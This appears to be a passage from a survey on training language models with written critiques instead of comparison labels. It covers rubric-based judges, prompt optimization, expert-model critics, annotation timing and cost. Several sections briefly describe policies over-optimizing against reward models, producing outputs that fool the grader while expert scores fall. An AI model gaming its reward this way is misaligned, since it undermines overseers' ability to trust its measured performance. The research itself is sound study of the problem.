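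Only 36,000 of the 164,000 training pairs had human critiques. For the others, an auxiliary model predicted the reward, and the team kept updating that model as the judge changed. In a test on HelpSteer3 alone, the team hid half the critiques, and the method did about as well with the remaining 18,000 or so as with all 36,000. Mixing the two kinds of reward without the auxiliary model was worse than using no critiques, which the team attributes to the conflicting signals.

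### Rubrics learned from 12,000 critiques

Reducing a critique to a single number discards most of its content. *EnGRICH* keeps more of it by turning critiques into rubrics, short lists of points that a good assessment of two particular outputs should make. For the 12,000 pairs with human critiques, a strong language model first extracts a reference rubric from each critique. A rubric generator then learns to write such rubrics from the prompt and the two outputs alone, so it can also write them for the 48,000 pairs that have only labels.

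A second model, the verifier, compares the judge's arguments with the rubric and marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the score is

2m / (2m + u + 2e),

so an incorrect point costs more than a missing one. A judge that matches two of four points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or about 0.57. As in the earlier method, the score adds to the reward only when the verdict is correct.

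The rubric also helps when the verdict is wrong. If all eight of the judge's attempts at a pair fail, their rewards are equal and the judge learns nothing from them. The system then shows the judge one failed attempt with the verifier's marks, without revealing the right answer, and asks for a revision. If the revision reaches the correct verdict, it replaces the failed attempt, and the judge can learn from the difference between the revision and the other attempts.

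The labels help improve the rubrics in turn. On pairs without critiques, the rubric generator earns more reward when its rubric scores assessments with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. On pairs with critiques, it must also reproduce the finer ranking implied by the human's reference rubric.

The team trained judges with 4 and 12 billion parameters on the same 60,000 labelled pairs. They also reran Wang and colleagues' method in this setting.

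| Training method | 4B, HelpSteer3, percent | 4B, average of seven tests, percent | 12B, HelpSteer3, percent | 12B, average of seven tests, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 75.2 | 65.9 | 75.8 | 67.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 75.0 | 66.3 | 75.6 | 67.2 |
| *EnGRICH*, rubric generator frozen after learning from critiques | 77.1 | 66.2 | 77.0 | 66.7 |
| *EnGRICH* | 77.1 | 69.2 | 77.7 | 70.3 |

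In this rerun, the earlier method was no better than training on verdicts alone, which casts doubt on its original gain of 2.6 points. The rerun used different base models and a third as many critiques, and a team testing its own method may tune a rival's less carefully. Still, an effect that disappears under these changes is probably small or sensitive to the setup.

The full *EnGRICH* method beat verdict-only training by about 3 points on average for both models. With the generator frozen (third row), the judges kept most or all of their advantage on HelpSteer3, the source of the critiques, but their average across the seven tests was close to that of the verdict-only models. This suggests that the criteria the generator had learned from critiques transferred to other kinds of data only after further training, much of it on ordinary labels.

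To find out how many critiques are necessary, the team kept all 60,000 labels and gave the system 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 critiques. This is the cleanest comparison in the paper because even the version without critiques had rubrics, a verifier and guided revisions. Accuracy had already improved at 3,000 critiques, or 5 percent of the pairs, and it kept improving up to 12,000. The team plots these scores without listing them, so it is hard to tell how much of the 3-point gain came from the critiques and how much from the rest of the method.

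### Spoken reasons as examples in a prompt

Both of those projects try to predict the judgement of people in general. Reasons could be more useful for predicting one person's judgement, since people apply different standards to the same outputs. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* without training a model. They asked 32 professional annotators for 4,200 judgements, half about which of two replies was more helpful and half about which was more harmless, with "neutral" as a third option. Each annotator then watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions aloud. These explanations took about five times as long to collect as the judgements.

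A language model then received one, two, four or eight of a person's judgements in its prompt and predicted that person's choice on 60 other items. In some versions, the prompt also included the spoken reasons or a record of the annotator's clicks, scrolling and pauses. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table gives accuracy averaged over four language models and, for prompts with examples, over the four example counts.

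| Material in the prompt | Harmlessness, percent | Helpfulness, percent |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 45.2 | 49.6 |
| Judgements | 48.9 | 50.1 |
| Judgements and interface records | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| Judgements and spoken reasons | 50.5 | 53.7 |
| Judgements, interface records and spoken reasons | 46.9 | 51.0 |

Adding reasons to the labels improved accuracy by 1.6 points on harmlessness and 3.6 on helpfulness. Compared with a prompt with no examples, most of the improvement on harmlessness came from the labels, while nearly all of the improvement on helpfulness came from the reasons. The interface records also made the prompt longer but reduced accuracy, so the reasons did not help just by adding length.

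The headline gain of 9.9 points is on harmlessness, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58.1 percent when given eight judgements with their reasons, compared with 48.2 percent when given no examples. This gain combines the effects of the labels and the reasons, and it comes from the best of many configurations. The same configuration gained 5.8 points on helpfulness.

Accuracy improved little beyond four examples. Across all the versions, accuracy on harmlessness rose from 44.4 percent with one example to 50.0 percent with four and 50.3 percent with eight. The helpfulness results levelled off in the same way.

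Each person's habits were also a strong predictor. He and colleagues compared their system with a rule that always predicts the option a person chooses most often, which requires labels but no reasons or language model. The system was 1.9 points less accurate than this rule on harmlessness and 4.2 points more accurate on helpfulness, and neither difference was statistically significant.

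## Experiments in which a strong model writes the feedback

People write critiques slowly, so experiments with human critics tend to be small, and few teams can repeat one at several sizes. A strong language model can critique as many outputs as an experiment needs and serve as the critic in every arm. It can also score every output of the model being trained, which shows how well training would go with unlimited expert attention. Human critics could not do this, because just reading 100,000 stories of 1,000 words at 250 words a minute would take about 6,700 hours.

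In May 2026, two researchers studied how few expert judgements a model needs on tasks with no answer key, such as writing fiction, by having strong models write the feedback. They found that written feedback could cut the number of expert samples by a factor of 3 to 50, depending on how much of the improvement one wants to keep.

### Training until the reward model fails

Each experiment trains a model, called the policy, using an expert and a reward model. The expert is a much stronger model that stands in for a human specialist, and each output it reads counts as one expert sample. The reward model is a weaker, cheaper model that grades the policy's outputs throughout training.

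In one setting, the policy is Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, which writes stories of about 1,000 words. The expert is Claude Opus 4.1. Its instructions are to demand logical coherence and mark down clichés and explicit philosophical musings. In the other setting, the policy is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, which reads a proposal for AI alignment research and plans the best first experiment that one person could finish in about a week. The expert is Claude Opus 4.5. Both experts write a detailed critique, deliberate about the score, and then give a number from 0 to 100.

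Training goes in rounds:

1. The policy writes several outputs for each prompt. The reward model grades them, and reinforcement learning makes the above-average ones more likely.
2. The researchers stop at the point of over-optimization, when the expert's scores for the outputs level off or fall.
3. The expert critiques and scores a fresh batch of the policy's current outputs.
4. The researchers update the reward model with this feedback.
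5. Training resumes from where it stopped.

The researchers updated the reward model either by changing only its prompt or by fine-tuning it. In the first method, they added either examples of the expert's grading or a rubric to the prompt. A language model wrote the rubric after studying cases in which the weak grader and the expert read the same story, and the rubric was meant to bring the weak grader closer to the expert. In the second method, they trained the reward model to reproduce the expert's grading traces, which consist of the critique, the deliberation and the score.

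Reinforcement learning here depends only on how an output compares with others for the same prompt. The researchers therefore compared the two graders by their advantages, an advantage being an output's score minus the average for its prompt. If each training step raises an output's probability in proportion to the advantage A that the reward model gives it, the expert's average score should change by about

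η · E[R(x, y) · A(x, y)],

where R is the expert's score and η the size of the step. This is positive when the two graders tend to prefer the same outputs. In practice the formula was too optimistic, and it predicted gains even while the expert's scores were falling. The researchers suspect sudden collapses, in which the policy's texts become incoherent or far too long.

Fresh feedback seems to matter because the policy's outputs change as it improves. When the researchers retrained Qwen3-8B from the beginning, the reward models from the second and third updates were good enough to reach the full improvement, but the one from the first update, which had learned only from the untrained policy's stories, was not. The 2023 summarization study found weaker signs of the same effect when it collected critiques over several rounds.

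### How much of the gap the feedback closed

The researchers measure success by the share of the performance gap recovered:

(S_method − S_start) / (S_expert − S_start).

All three terms are average scores given by the expert. S_start is the policy's score before training, S_expert its score after training in which the expert graded every output, and S_method its score after training with the cheaper method. If S_start were 40, S_expert 60 and S_method 47, the method would have recovered 35 percent of the gap between S_start and S_expert.

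Training with the expert grading everything used about 100,000 expert scores. The last column below divides that figure by the reported reduction.

| Setting | Source of the reward | Gap recovered, percent | Reduction in expert samples | Approximate expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | Weak model's own grades | 8 | – | Only to decide when to stop |
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | Updated prompt | Up to 35 | 50 times | 2,000 |
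| Stories, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, small budgets | About 80 | Up to 20 times | 5,000 |
| Stories, Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuning, largest budget | 100 | 3 times | 33,000 |
| Research plans, Haiku 4.5 | Weak model's own grades | 39 | – | Only to decide when to stop |
| Research plans, Haiku 4.5 | Updated prompt | Up to 35 | 30 times | 3,300 |
| Research plans, Haiku 4.5 | Fine-tuning | 100 | 10 times | 10,000 |

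For stories, closing the last fifth of the gap took the most expert samples. A run that began with 3,000 samples and added 1,500 per round recovered about as much of the gap as one that began with 9,000 and added 4,500. Both became unstable in later rounds, which the researchers think better training settings might have prevented. Only the largest run, with 20,000 samples at the start and 10,000 more per round, closed the gap.

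Fine-tuning on few samples made the reward model agree less with the expert than before. The researchers estimated that the minimum needed is somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples, so a project with a few hundred expert critiques would have to rely on the prompt instead.

For research plans, updating the prompt reached 35 percent, slightly below the 39 percent from the weak model's own grades, so "30 times fewer samples" refers to feedback that did not help. The researchers suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade. Fine-tuning on the expert's feedback did help, and it accounts for the other 61 points.

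### What the ratios are measured against

The reference run uses each expert score once and then discards it. Each training step for the stories uses 64 scores, so 100,000 scores last about 1,560 steps. Any reward model avoids this waste, including one trained on ordinary comparison labels. The factors of 10 or 20 therefore combine the benefit of having a reward model with the benefit of training it on written feedback.

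The reference also consists of scores, which have no fixed conversion rate to comparison labels. Eight scores are enough to rank the eight stories that the policy writes for one prompt. Ranking them by comparisons alone takes at least 16 comparisons in the worst case, since eight stories have 40,320 possible orders and each comparison can at best halve the number that remain. But a reward model doesn't need complete rankings, so it might learn enough from far fewer comparisons. The study has no comparison-label arm to test this.

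The results are also uncertain because the researchers ran each method with only one or two random seeds, on two tasks. Runs with identical data differed noticeably between seeds, though by less than the methods differed from each other. This variation is too small to explain the gap between 8 and 80 percent, but it might explain the difference between a 20-fold and a 10-fold saving.

### Scores alone and critiques alone

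A comparison at equal budgets is more informative about written feedback than the ratios are. For the stories, the researchers trained another reward model on the expert's scores without the critiques. They used the largest budget, which had closed the gap when the reward model was trained on full grading traces. In every round, the policy over-optimized against the score-only reward model within 200 steps. Each update restored the reward model's agreement with the expert, but agreement fell sharply again within a few hundred steps.

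They also tried the opposite, keeping the critiques and discarding the scores. The reward model used the expert's critique of a story to write its own assessment and score. The researchers threw out any assessment that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the reward model on the rest, so that it learned to reach the same judgement without the critique. With 3,000 samples at the start and 1,500 per round, this recovered about 80 percent of the gap. Full grading traces in the same quantity did no better. The critiques evidently contained most of the information in the scores, along with some that the scores left out.

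This is strong evidence that the text helped, but the reward models differ in more than their training data. The score-only model computes a score directly from its internal representation of the story, while the others write an assessment first. Writing an assessment may make a grader harder to fool, whatever it learned from. The researchers could have separated the two effects by training a reward model that writes assessments but learns only from whether its final score matches the expert's. The verdict-only judges in the EnGRICH experiments worked in roughly this way, with comparison labels instead of scores. Adding human critiques and the machinery to use them improved their accuracy by only about 3 points. However, those judges faced fixed test questions. Training pushes a policy toward outputs that fool the reward model, so a small difference in accuracy could matter much more there.

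### Rewriting a prompt

Other methods use written feedback to change a model's instructions without changing its weights. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan et al., 2025) improves the prompts of systems that call a language model several times. For example, HotpotQA questions draw on several Wikipedia articles, so the system searches, summarises what it found, searches again and then answers.

GEPA runs such a system on three training questions. A program scores each run and returns a note, such as a list of the relevant articles the search missed. A language model reads the prompt, the records of the runs and the notes, then rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same three questions, GEPA tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool. The prompt for the second search was at first a one-line request for a query. After optimization, it included instructions to look for what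 the first search had missed, for instance by searching for a whole region if the first search had found only the population of one parish in it.

Agrawal and colleagues used Qwen3-8B to compare GEPA with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that favours above-average answers. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task, where a rollout is one run of the system together with its evaluation.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | Rollouts used by GEPA |
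|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, questions across several articles | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench, exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer, evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, private information | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench, mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

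GEPA beat GRPO on five of the six tasks and used between 3.4 and 13 times fewer rollouts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer comes from IFBench, and it compares the 678 rollouts GEPA took to find its best prompt with all the rollouts in GRPO's run. GRPO was also a weak baseline on IFBench, where it did worse than the original prompt. On AIME, GRPO was better by 6 points. A prompt may help less when a model lacks the skill to solve a problem than when it lacks an instruction.

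GEPA appears even more sample-efficient when only training rollouts are counted. It uses most of its rollouts for validation, which requires only scores. It reached its best results with 79 to 737 training rollouts, the only ones that produce text for it to learn from. If people wrote that text, a few hundred notes might be enough. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that human graders' explanations could serve this purpose, but they didn't test it.

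These experiments do not measure human effort, because programs graded all the rollouts. HotpotQA and HoVer each have 150 training questions, which GRPO reused many times, so additional rollouts took computing time but no further annotation.

The notes also contain more information than GRPO's reward, which is a single number. For HotpotQA and HoVer, they list the articles still to be found, which is part of the answer key, as in the theoretical case where feedback corrects the first error. For PUPA, the note only splits the score into one number for answer quality and one for how much private information leaked. Some of GEPA's advantage may therefore come from finer information that a better reward could also have conveyed.

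The search strategy contributed too. GEPA picks the next prompt to revise from among those that do best on at least one validation question, which preserves several approaches. When it instead always revised the prompt with the best overall score, using the same written feedback, the average gain on four tasks fell from 12.4 points to 6.1.

### A comparison with and without its reason

*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) comes closer to testing critiques against comparison labels. An evaluator compares each new version of a text with the best one so far, picks the better one and explains why. A language model then reads the best version and all the explanations and writes the next attempt. Each piece of feedback is a comparison label with a written reason, so an experiment can test labels alone by removing the reasons.

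The team tested this on the design of drug-like molecules, which can be written as lines of text. Each molecule's score is a simulation's estimate of how tightly it binds to a protein, minus a penalty if the molecule is unlike a drug. The table shows the average score for six proteins, and higher scores are better.

| What the language model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons and written feedback | 9.91 |
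| Comparisons only | 8.17 |
| Nothing, with the best of many independent attempts kept | 8.13 |
| Written feedback shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

With comparisons alone, the model did hardly better than repeated guessing. Shuffled feedback did worse than no feedback, so the improvement came from the content of the text. A separate check supports this. In 81 percent of 400 cases, a language model judged that new molecules followed the true feedback more closely than scrambled feedback.

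Almost half of the average gain of 1.7 points comes from one protein, ADRB1, for which the text raised the score from 5.86 to 10.62. The average gain for the other five proteins was about 1.1 points. The value 8.793 ± 0.921 appears for two different proteins in two different arms, which looks like a copying error. Lee and colleagues also write that with half of the feedback shuffled, the results for the proteins ADRB1 and PGR still exceed the 99.9th percentile of a database of 260,000 molecules, but their own figures put PGR at 8.92, below the 9.26 it would need.

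A method that learned from numerical scores reached 9.46, much better than the comparison-only arm. It fitted a statistical model to the scores of earlier molecules and used that model to choose the next ones. It also represented molecules as graphs, which gave it structural information that a line of text obscures. However, the comparison-only arm seems to have used comparisons poorly, because it trained no reward model that could have screened candidates before the next test.

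The written feedback also contained more information than an ordinary explanation of a choice. Software supplied the chemical properties of each molecule, similar compounds from databases and details of the simulated binding. A chemist might write something comparable, but most annotators could not. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on strong evaluators, which are scarce in some fields.

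Feedback Descent was also tested on four of GEPA's tasks with the same model. It beat GRPO on all four and GEPA on two. But the GRPO results came from Agrawal and colleagues' paper, so this is not an independent test of reinforcement learning.

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later compared the methods afresh, with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, as the learner and the much larger Qwen3-235B as the critic. On a logic puzzle called Knights and Knaves, Feedback Descent solved 5.5 percent of the problems, no more than the untrained model, while GRPO solved 37.3 percent. On competition mathematics, GRPO was ahead by about 11 to 13 points on the larger test. Feedback Descent won clearly only on stories, scoring 8.25 out of 10 against 6.83. That advantage did not carry over to a broader writing test, where it scored 5.30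 and the untrained model 5.71. Like the AIME result for GEPA, these results suggest that rewriting text works best when the model already has the skill and needs direction.

Song and colleagues use the critiques in reinforcement learning in two ways. In one method, the learner revises its answer after reading the critique, and training then makes the revision more likely as a reply to the original question. This resembles ILF, but it weights each revision by how far its reward exceeds the average reward of the first attempts, so the learner also learns from failed revisions. In the other, the learner practises predicting the critique. Models trained with these methods solved 80.2 and 88.0 percent of the Knights and Knaves problems, and they beat GRPO by about 2 to 8 points on the larger mathematics test. The revision method worked less well when the critic said only whether the answer was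 correct. Each run used thousands of critiques, so the study shows that rich feedback can improve on reward alone, but not that a model can learn well from few annotations.

### From a model critic to a human one

Experiments with model critics can show that a training method can use written feedback, and how methods compare when everything else is equal. Some findings from the 2026 story experiments probably also apply to human experts. Experts may not need to give calibrated scores if their critiques are detailed, and their critiques of an improved model's outputs are probably more useful than further critiques of the original's. The size of the savings is harder to generalize to them.

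The length of the feedback in one sample varies greatly. The expert model that judged research plans could use up to 32,000 tokens for reasoning and another 32,000 for its report, while the annotators in the 2023 summarization study wrote about 20 tokens per critique. If a human expert took three times as long to write a useful critique as to give a score, a 20-fold saving in samples would be less than a 7-fold saving in time.

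A critique's quality matters as much as its length, and not every model is a good critic. Tayal and colleagues note that correction works less well when the critic shares the blind spots of the model it corrects. A much stronger critic avoids some of this problem because it has knowledge the learner lacks. Its feedback then transfers knowledge as well as preferences, whereas an ordinary annotator choosing the better of two stories may have no such knowledge to give.

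Model critics may also judge fiction differently from human readers. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), models and people scored the same human-written stories. Their rankings for surprise had a correlation of only 0.01, and agreement on the other qualities was weak at best. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) found a similar mismatch outside fiction, with a correlation of only 0.159 between human reviewers' and models' scores on qualities such as a work's contribution.

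The story experiments still measure how efficiently a reward model can learn one critic's preferences, since the expert's scores are the target by definition. But a policy that recovered the whole gap learned to write stories that Claude Opus 4.1 scores highly, and human readers might not find those stories better.

Human experts would also be a less consistent target. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that experts who applied the same tests of creative writing agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.41 overall and 0.27 to 0.66 on individual tests. A single model that follows one set of instructions also varies in its judgements, but its critiques don't mix several people's tastes. A reward model trained on critiques from a group of people would have to learn either an average of their tastes or each person's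 separately, and both would probably take more critiques than the model-critic experiments needed.

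## Annotation time and cost

Researchers who collected written critiques usually counted the items annotated, but three studies of language-model outputs also timed the annotators. In those studies, writing a critique added between half a minute and five minutes per item.

| Study | Outputs | Comparison alone, seconds | Text feedback, seconds | What the text-feedback time covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
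| Scheurer and colleagues | Short summaries | 61.5 | 182.5 | A critique of a third summary |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Long answers about a document | 419 | 455 | The comparison and marked passages in both answers |
| He and colleagues, harmlessness | Chatbot replies | 56.2 | 364.7 | The comparison and a spoken explanation |
| He and colleagues, helpfulness | Chatbot replies | 57.4 | 332.7 | The comparison and a spoken explanation |

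### What the clocks measured

Scheurer and colleagues took their times from the 200 development posts and ignored any task that took under 20 seconds or over 7 minutes. Leaving out quick comparisons and slow critiques makes the difference in time look smaller, so the true ratio of critique time to comparison time was probably somewhat above three, unless most of the slowest critiques included breaks.

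The ratio is harder to interpret because annotators read each Reddit post once and then did all three tasks, starting with the comparison. The paper does not specify which task's time includes reading the post. Suppose reading took 30 seconds. If the comparison time includes it, a critique done on its own would take 212.5 seconds and a comparison 61.5, so the critique would take 3.5 times as long. If neither time includes it, the figures are 212.5 and 91.5, or 2.3 times as long. Annotators had also seen two other summaries of the post before writing the critique, which probably helped them notice what the third one lacked.

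Writing the ideal summary took 195.5 seconds, 13 more than writing the critique. The standard error of that difference is about 9 seconds, so the data do not firmly establish that critiques are quicker to write. Annotators also wrote the summary last, just after identifying the main fault to avoid, which may have shortened the time it took.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that marking passages and ticking reasons added only 36 seconds to the comparison of two answers, although annotators marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 reasons per pair on average. That is less than one second per reason, so annotators presumably marked passages as they read rather than after the comparison. The team explains that comparing two long answers already requires careful reading and reasoning, so recording the reasons adds little time. In describing the timing, they do not state whether the same people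 did both the comparison alone and the full protocol. If faster annotators did the full protocol, the measured overhead would be too small.

He and colleagues had annotators watch replays of their sessions and explain aloud how they had understood the conversation, how they had evaluated the replies and why they had chosen as they did. These explanations averaged 308.5 seconds for harmlessness and 275.3 for helpfulness. The medians were lower, at 280.6 and 209.8 seconds, because some explanations ran very long. The team also removed pauses of more than 30 seconds from the judgement times, but counted the full length of the recording as the time for reasons. Someone who speaks at 150 words a minute says about 700 words in 280 seconds, compared with the 20 or so tokens in a critique from the summarization study. The roughly fivefold difference in time therefore reflects a long spoken explanation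 of each decision, and a one-sentence reason given on the spot would take much less time.

### When reading takes most of the time

The length of the outputs probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Let p be the time to read the prompt and any source document, r the time to read one output, c the time to choose between two outputs, and w the time to write a critique. Then

comparison = p + 2r + c,

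critique = p + r + w.

A critique takes less time than a pairwise label when w − c < r, that is, when the extra time spent writing is less than the time it takes to read a second output.

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, measured reading and judging time separately. Crowd workers either graded how relevant one web page was to a search query or chose the more relevant of two pages. They clicked a button to see the answer options, and the study counted the time before the click as reading and the time after it as judging. A comparison took 34.17 seconds, including 1.79 seconds of judging, while a rating took 24.24 seconds, including 2.60 seconds of judging. Workers had probably made up their minds before they clicked, so the judging times are too low, but reading clearly took most of the time.

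Reading two pages took only 1.5 times as long as reading one (32.4 seconds against 21.6). Workers read the query once in either case, and each page appeared in 11 pairs, so they may often have already seen a page. A developer who shows the same outputs in several comparisons would save time in the same way.

The formula gives a rough estimate of when critiques become quicker. At 250 words a minute, reading one of the summaries in the 2023 study takes about 5 seconds. The critique took 121 seconds longer than the comparison although it involved one summary fewer, so w − c was about 126 seconds. A person can read about 525 words in that time, so critiquing one answer would be quicker than comparing two once the answers exceeded about 500 words, if writing a critique took no longer for long outputs. The threshold would be about 650 words if the 61.5 seconds also included half a minute of reading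 the post.

The answers in the span study may be near this length, since annotators highlighted an average of about 415 words in each. They always read both answers, so the study does not show how long it takes to critique just one. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest testing this, along with cheaper versions in which annotators mark only the one or two passages they feel most strongly about, or mark passages without giving reasons. In the robot study by Yang and colleagues, typing a phrase about one movement took less time than watching two and choosing between them.

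Ratings also require reading only one output, but choosing a number can be slow. *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (Bethi, Jhade and colleagues, 2026) timed five people who judged paintings. A rating took 27.28 seconds and a comparison 10.71, whereas ratings were faster than comparisons for web pages. People can take in a painting quickly, so most of the rating time probably goes to choosing a number. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that eight people who judged image captions were also faster with comparisons. Both samples are small and come from the same university department.

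Ratings also save time when a developer wants to rank many outputs. Rating 12 web pages takes about 5 minutes at the measured speed, while comparing all 66 pairs takes about 38. Sorting reduces the number of comparisons to 30, or 17 minutes, if the judgements are consistent enough to infer some from others. Hui and Berberich found that they were consistent enough when workers had to pick a winner. When most workers preferred A to B and B to C, most also preferred A to C in 96 percent of the triples. With a "tie" option, the figure fell to 75 percent.

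### What a fixed time budget buys

Neither the summarization study nor the span study gave both methods the same amount of annotator time, but the measured times allow a conversion between critiques and comparisons. At 182.5 seconds each, 5,000 critiques take 253 hours. In that time, annotators could make about 14,800 comparisons. Making 1,000 comparisons takes 17 hours, enough time to write 337 critiques. The table repeats the calculation for the other two studies, using the average of the two tasks for spoken reasons.

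| Times measured on | Hours for 5,000 items with text feedback | Comparisons in the same time | Items with text feedback in the time of 1,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries, written critiques | 253 | 14,800 | 337 |
| Long answers, marked passages | 632 | 5,400 | 921 |
| Chatbot replies, spoken reasons | 484 | 30,700 | 163 |

Whether text feedback or comparisons are the better use of annotators' time varies by row. Suppose one item with text feedback improved a model as much as two comparison labels, so the 5,000 items were worth 10,000 labels. For short summaries, annotators could make 14,800 comparisons in the same time, so comparisons would be better. For long answers they could make only 5,400, so text feedback would be much better. With spoken reasons, comparisons would be worth three times as much as the feedback. In the last two rows, each item with text feedback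 also includes a comparison, so a developer who pays for the text also gets the label.

The standard errors of the two averages give the figure of 14,800 a range of about 12,000 to 17,500, which does not account for where the reading time falls.

The conversion also applies to the best system in the 2023 study, which used both critiques and comparison labels. Collecting one of each took 244 seconds per post, or 339 hours for 5,000 posts. Annotators could have made about 19,800 comparisons in that time. The team collected only 5,000 comparisons of its own, so it is unclear whether the critiques helped more than spending the same time on more comparisons would have.

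However, each additional comparison improves the reward model less. Its accuracy rose from 67.2 percent with 1,000 labels to 73.4 percent with 5,000. If it continued to rise by the same amount for every fivefold increase in labels, it would reach about 78 percent with 14,800. In the bell-curve model used earlier for best-of-64 sampling, the expected gain would rise only from about 1.6 to 1.8 standard deviations. Matching the two methods on time would thus widen the lead of comparison labels in that study, but perhaps not by much. The methods could also be matched by giving ILF only 1,685 critiques, the number annotators could write in the 85 hours that 5,000 comparisons took.

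The same reasoning may favour explanations when a prompt has room for only a few examples. Giving one judgement with a spoken reason took about as long as giving six without, but predictions of a person's choices improved little beyond four examples. He and colleagues compared equal numbers of judgements, so they did not test whether one explained judgement improves predictions more than six unexplained ones.

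### Prices

Scheurer and colleagues spent $40,000 on collecting their dataset and on human evaluations of their models. They do not split the total between the two, so the price of a critique is unknown. The three main annotations took 439.5 seconds per post on the development posts. At that speed, annotating the 5,000 training posts would have taken about 610 hours.

Hourly pay in another study gives a sense of the likely share. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $18 an hour. At that rate, the 610 hours would cost about $11,000. The remaining $29,000 would have to cover the evaluations, the labelling company's charges and any higher wages for people who write well. The same rate puts prices on the times measured in all three studies:

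| Annotation | Time, seconds | Cost at $18 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of short summaries | 61.5 | $0.31 |
| Critique of a short summary | 182.5 | $0.91 |
| Ideal summary | 195.5 | $0.98 |
| Comparison of long answers | 419 | $2.10 |
| Comparison of long answers with marked passages | 455 | $2.28 |
| Comparison of chatbot replies | 57 | $0.28 |
| Comparison of chatbot replies with spoken reasons | 349 | $1.74 |

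Comparing long answers costs more than twice as much as critiquing a short summary, so a price per label is hard to interpret without the length of the texts.

Pay varies just as widely. Bansal and colleagues paid $1,000 for 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, or about 17 cents per judgment. Hui and Berberich paid about 2 cents per comparison and 1 cent per rating. They paid the same amount per page read, so a comparison earned twice as much as a rating, although it took only 1.4 times as long. At the measured speeds, their pay works out to less than $2 an hour.

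Labels from a language model cost less than human labels could at either hourly rate. Bansal and colleagues paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons by GPT-3.5-Turbo, about 1.3 cents each, and $150 for 24,600 ratings, about 0.6 cents each. Each comparison cost more partly because the team requested it twice, with the responses in both orders, to cancel any preference for the response shown first. These are 2023 prices, and OpenAI has since replaced the model.

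Methods that train on critiques also need computing to turn them into refinements, but CH-Wang and colleagues found that this rewriting took negligible time and money compared with human annotation.

### Agreement and skill

When annotators disagree, a developer may ask several people to judge each item and take the majority view, which multiplies the cost. Hui and Berberich collected at least three judgements of every item. Agreement between workers, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50 when they had to choose the better page, 0.25 when they could also call a tie, and 0.17 for ratings. Comparisons took longer than ratings but were more consistent, though allowing ties removed much of the gain in consistency.

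Ratings and comparisons can also disagree about the same outputs. Bansal and colleagues asked some people to rate two responses separately and asked others which was better. The ratings implied a different result from the direct comparison in 58 percent of cases, including those where one method gave a tie and the other a winner. The disagreements were mostly over responses of similar quality.

The form of feedback also affected the evaluation of trained models. The team trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both supplied by GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each for best-of-64 sampling. When human judges compared outputs directly, the comparison-trained system beat the original model by 11.2 points and the rating-trained system beat it by 5.3. When judges gave ratings, the gains were 4 and 5 points respectively. Most experiments with critiques test systems by direct comparison,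 which might similarly favour those trained on comparison labels, though nobody seems to have checked this.

Agreement is harder to define for critiques than for labels. In the span study, all the annotators worked on the same 100 items but almost never marked the same passages for the same reasons. CH-Wang and colleagues do not regard this as real disagreement, because annotators did not have to list every fault and might well accept faults that others had marked. Still, a developer cannot take a majority vote over critiques as easily as over labels. Three critiques of an output give three partial lists of faults, which may be more useful than three votes or may contain contradictory advice.

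Checking text also takes more skilled labour. Hui and Berberich mixed in questions with known answers and excluded workers whose accuracy fell below 70 percent, a check that can be automated. Scheurer et al. read samples of the critiques and ideal summaries themselves before approving 31 annotators, and kept revising the instructions during the project. Jin et al. had a second person check every record. He et al. used professional annotators, gave them ten practice items and let them rest after every batch of ten because explaining decisions was tiring. The measured seconds per item include none of this work, so they probably understate the cost of text feedback more than the cost of comparisons.

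### Feedback that users write unasked

Some critiques require no paid annotator. Chatbot users already read the answers for their own purposes, and they often tell the chatbot that an answer is wrong or ask again in different words. The developer still has to pay to find these messages and decide which ones to trust.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for feedback in users' messages in a public collection of a million conversations with 25 language models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations with more than one exchange and excluded those that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback, and there were 101 instances in all.

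| What the user did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Repeated or rephrased the request | 37 |
| Asked for clarification | 24 |
| Pointed out an error and explained it or how to fix it | 18 |
| Pointed out an error without explaining | 13 |
| Confirmed that the answer was good or gave thanks | 9 |

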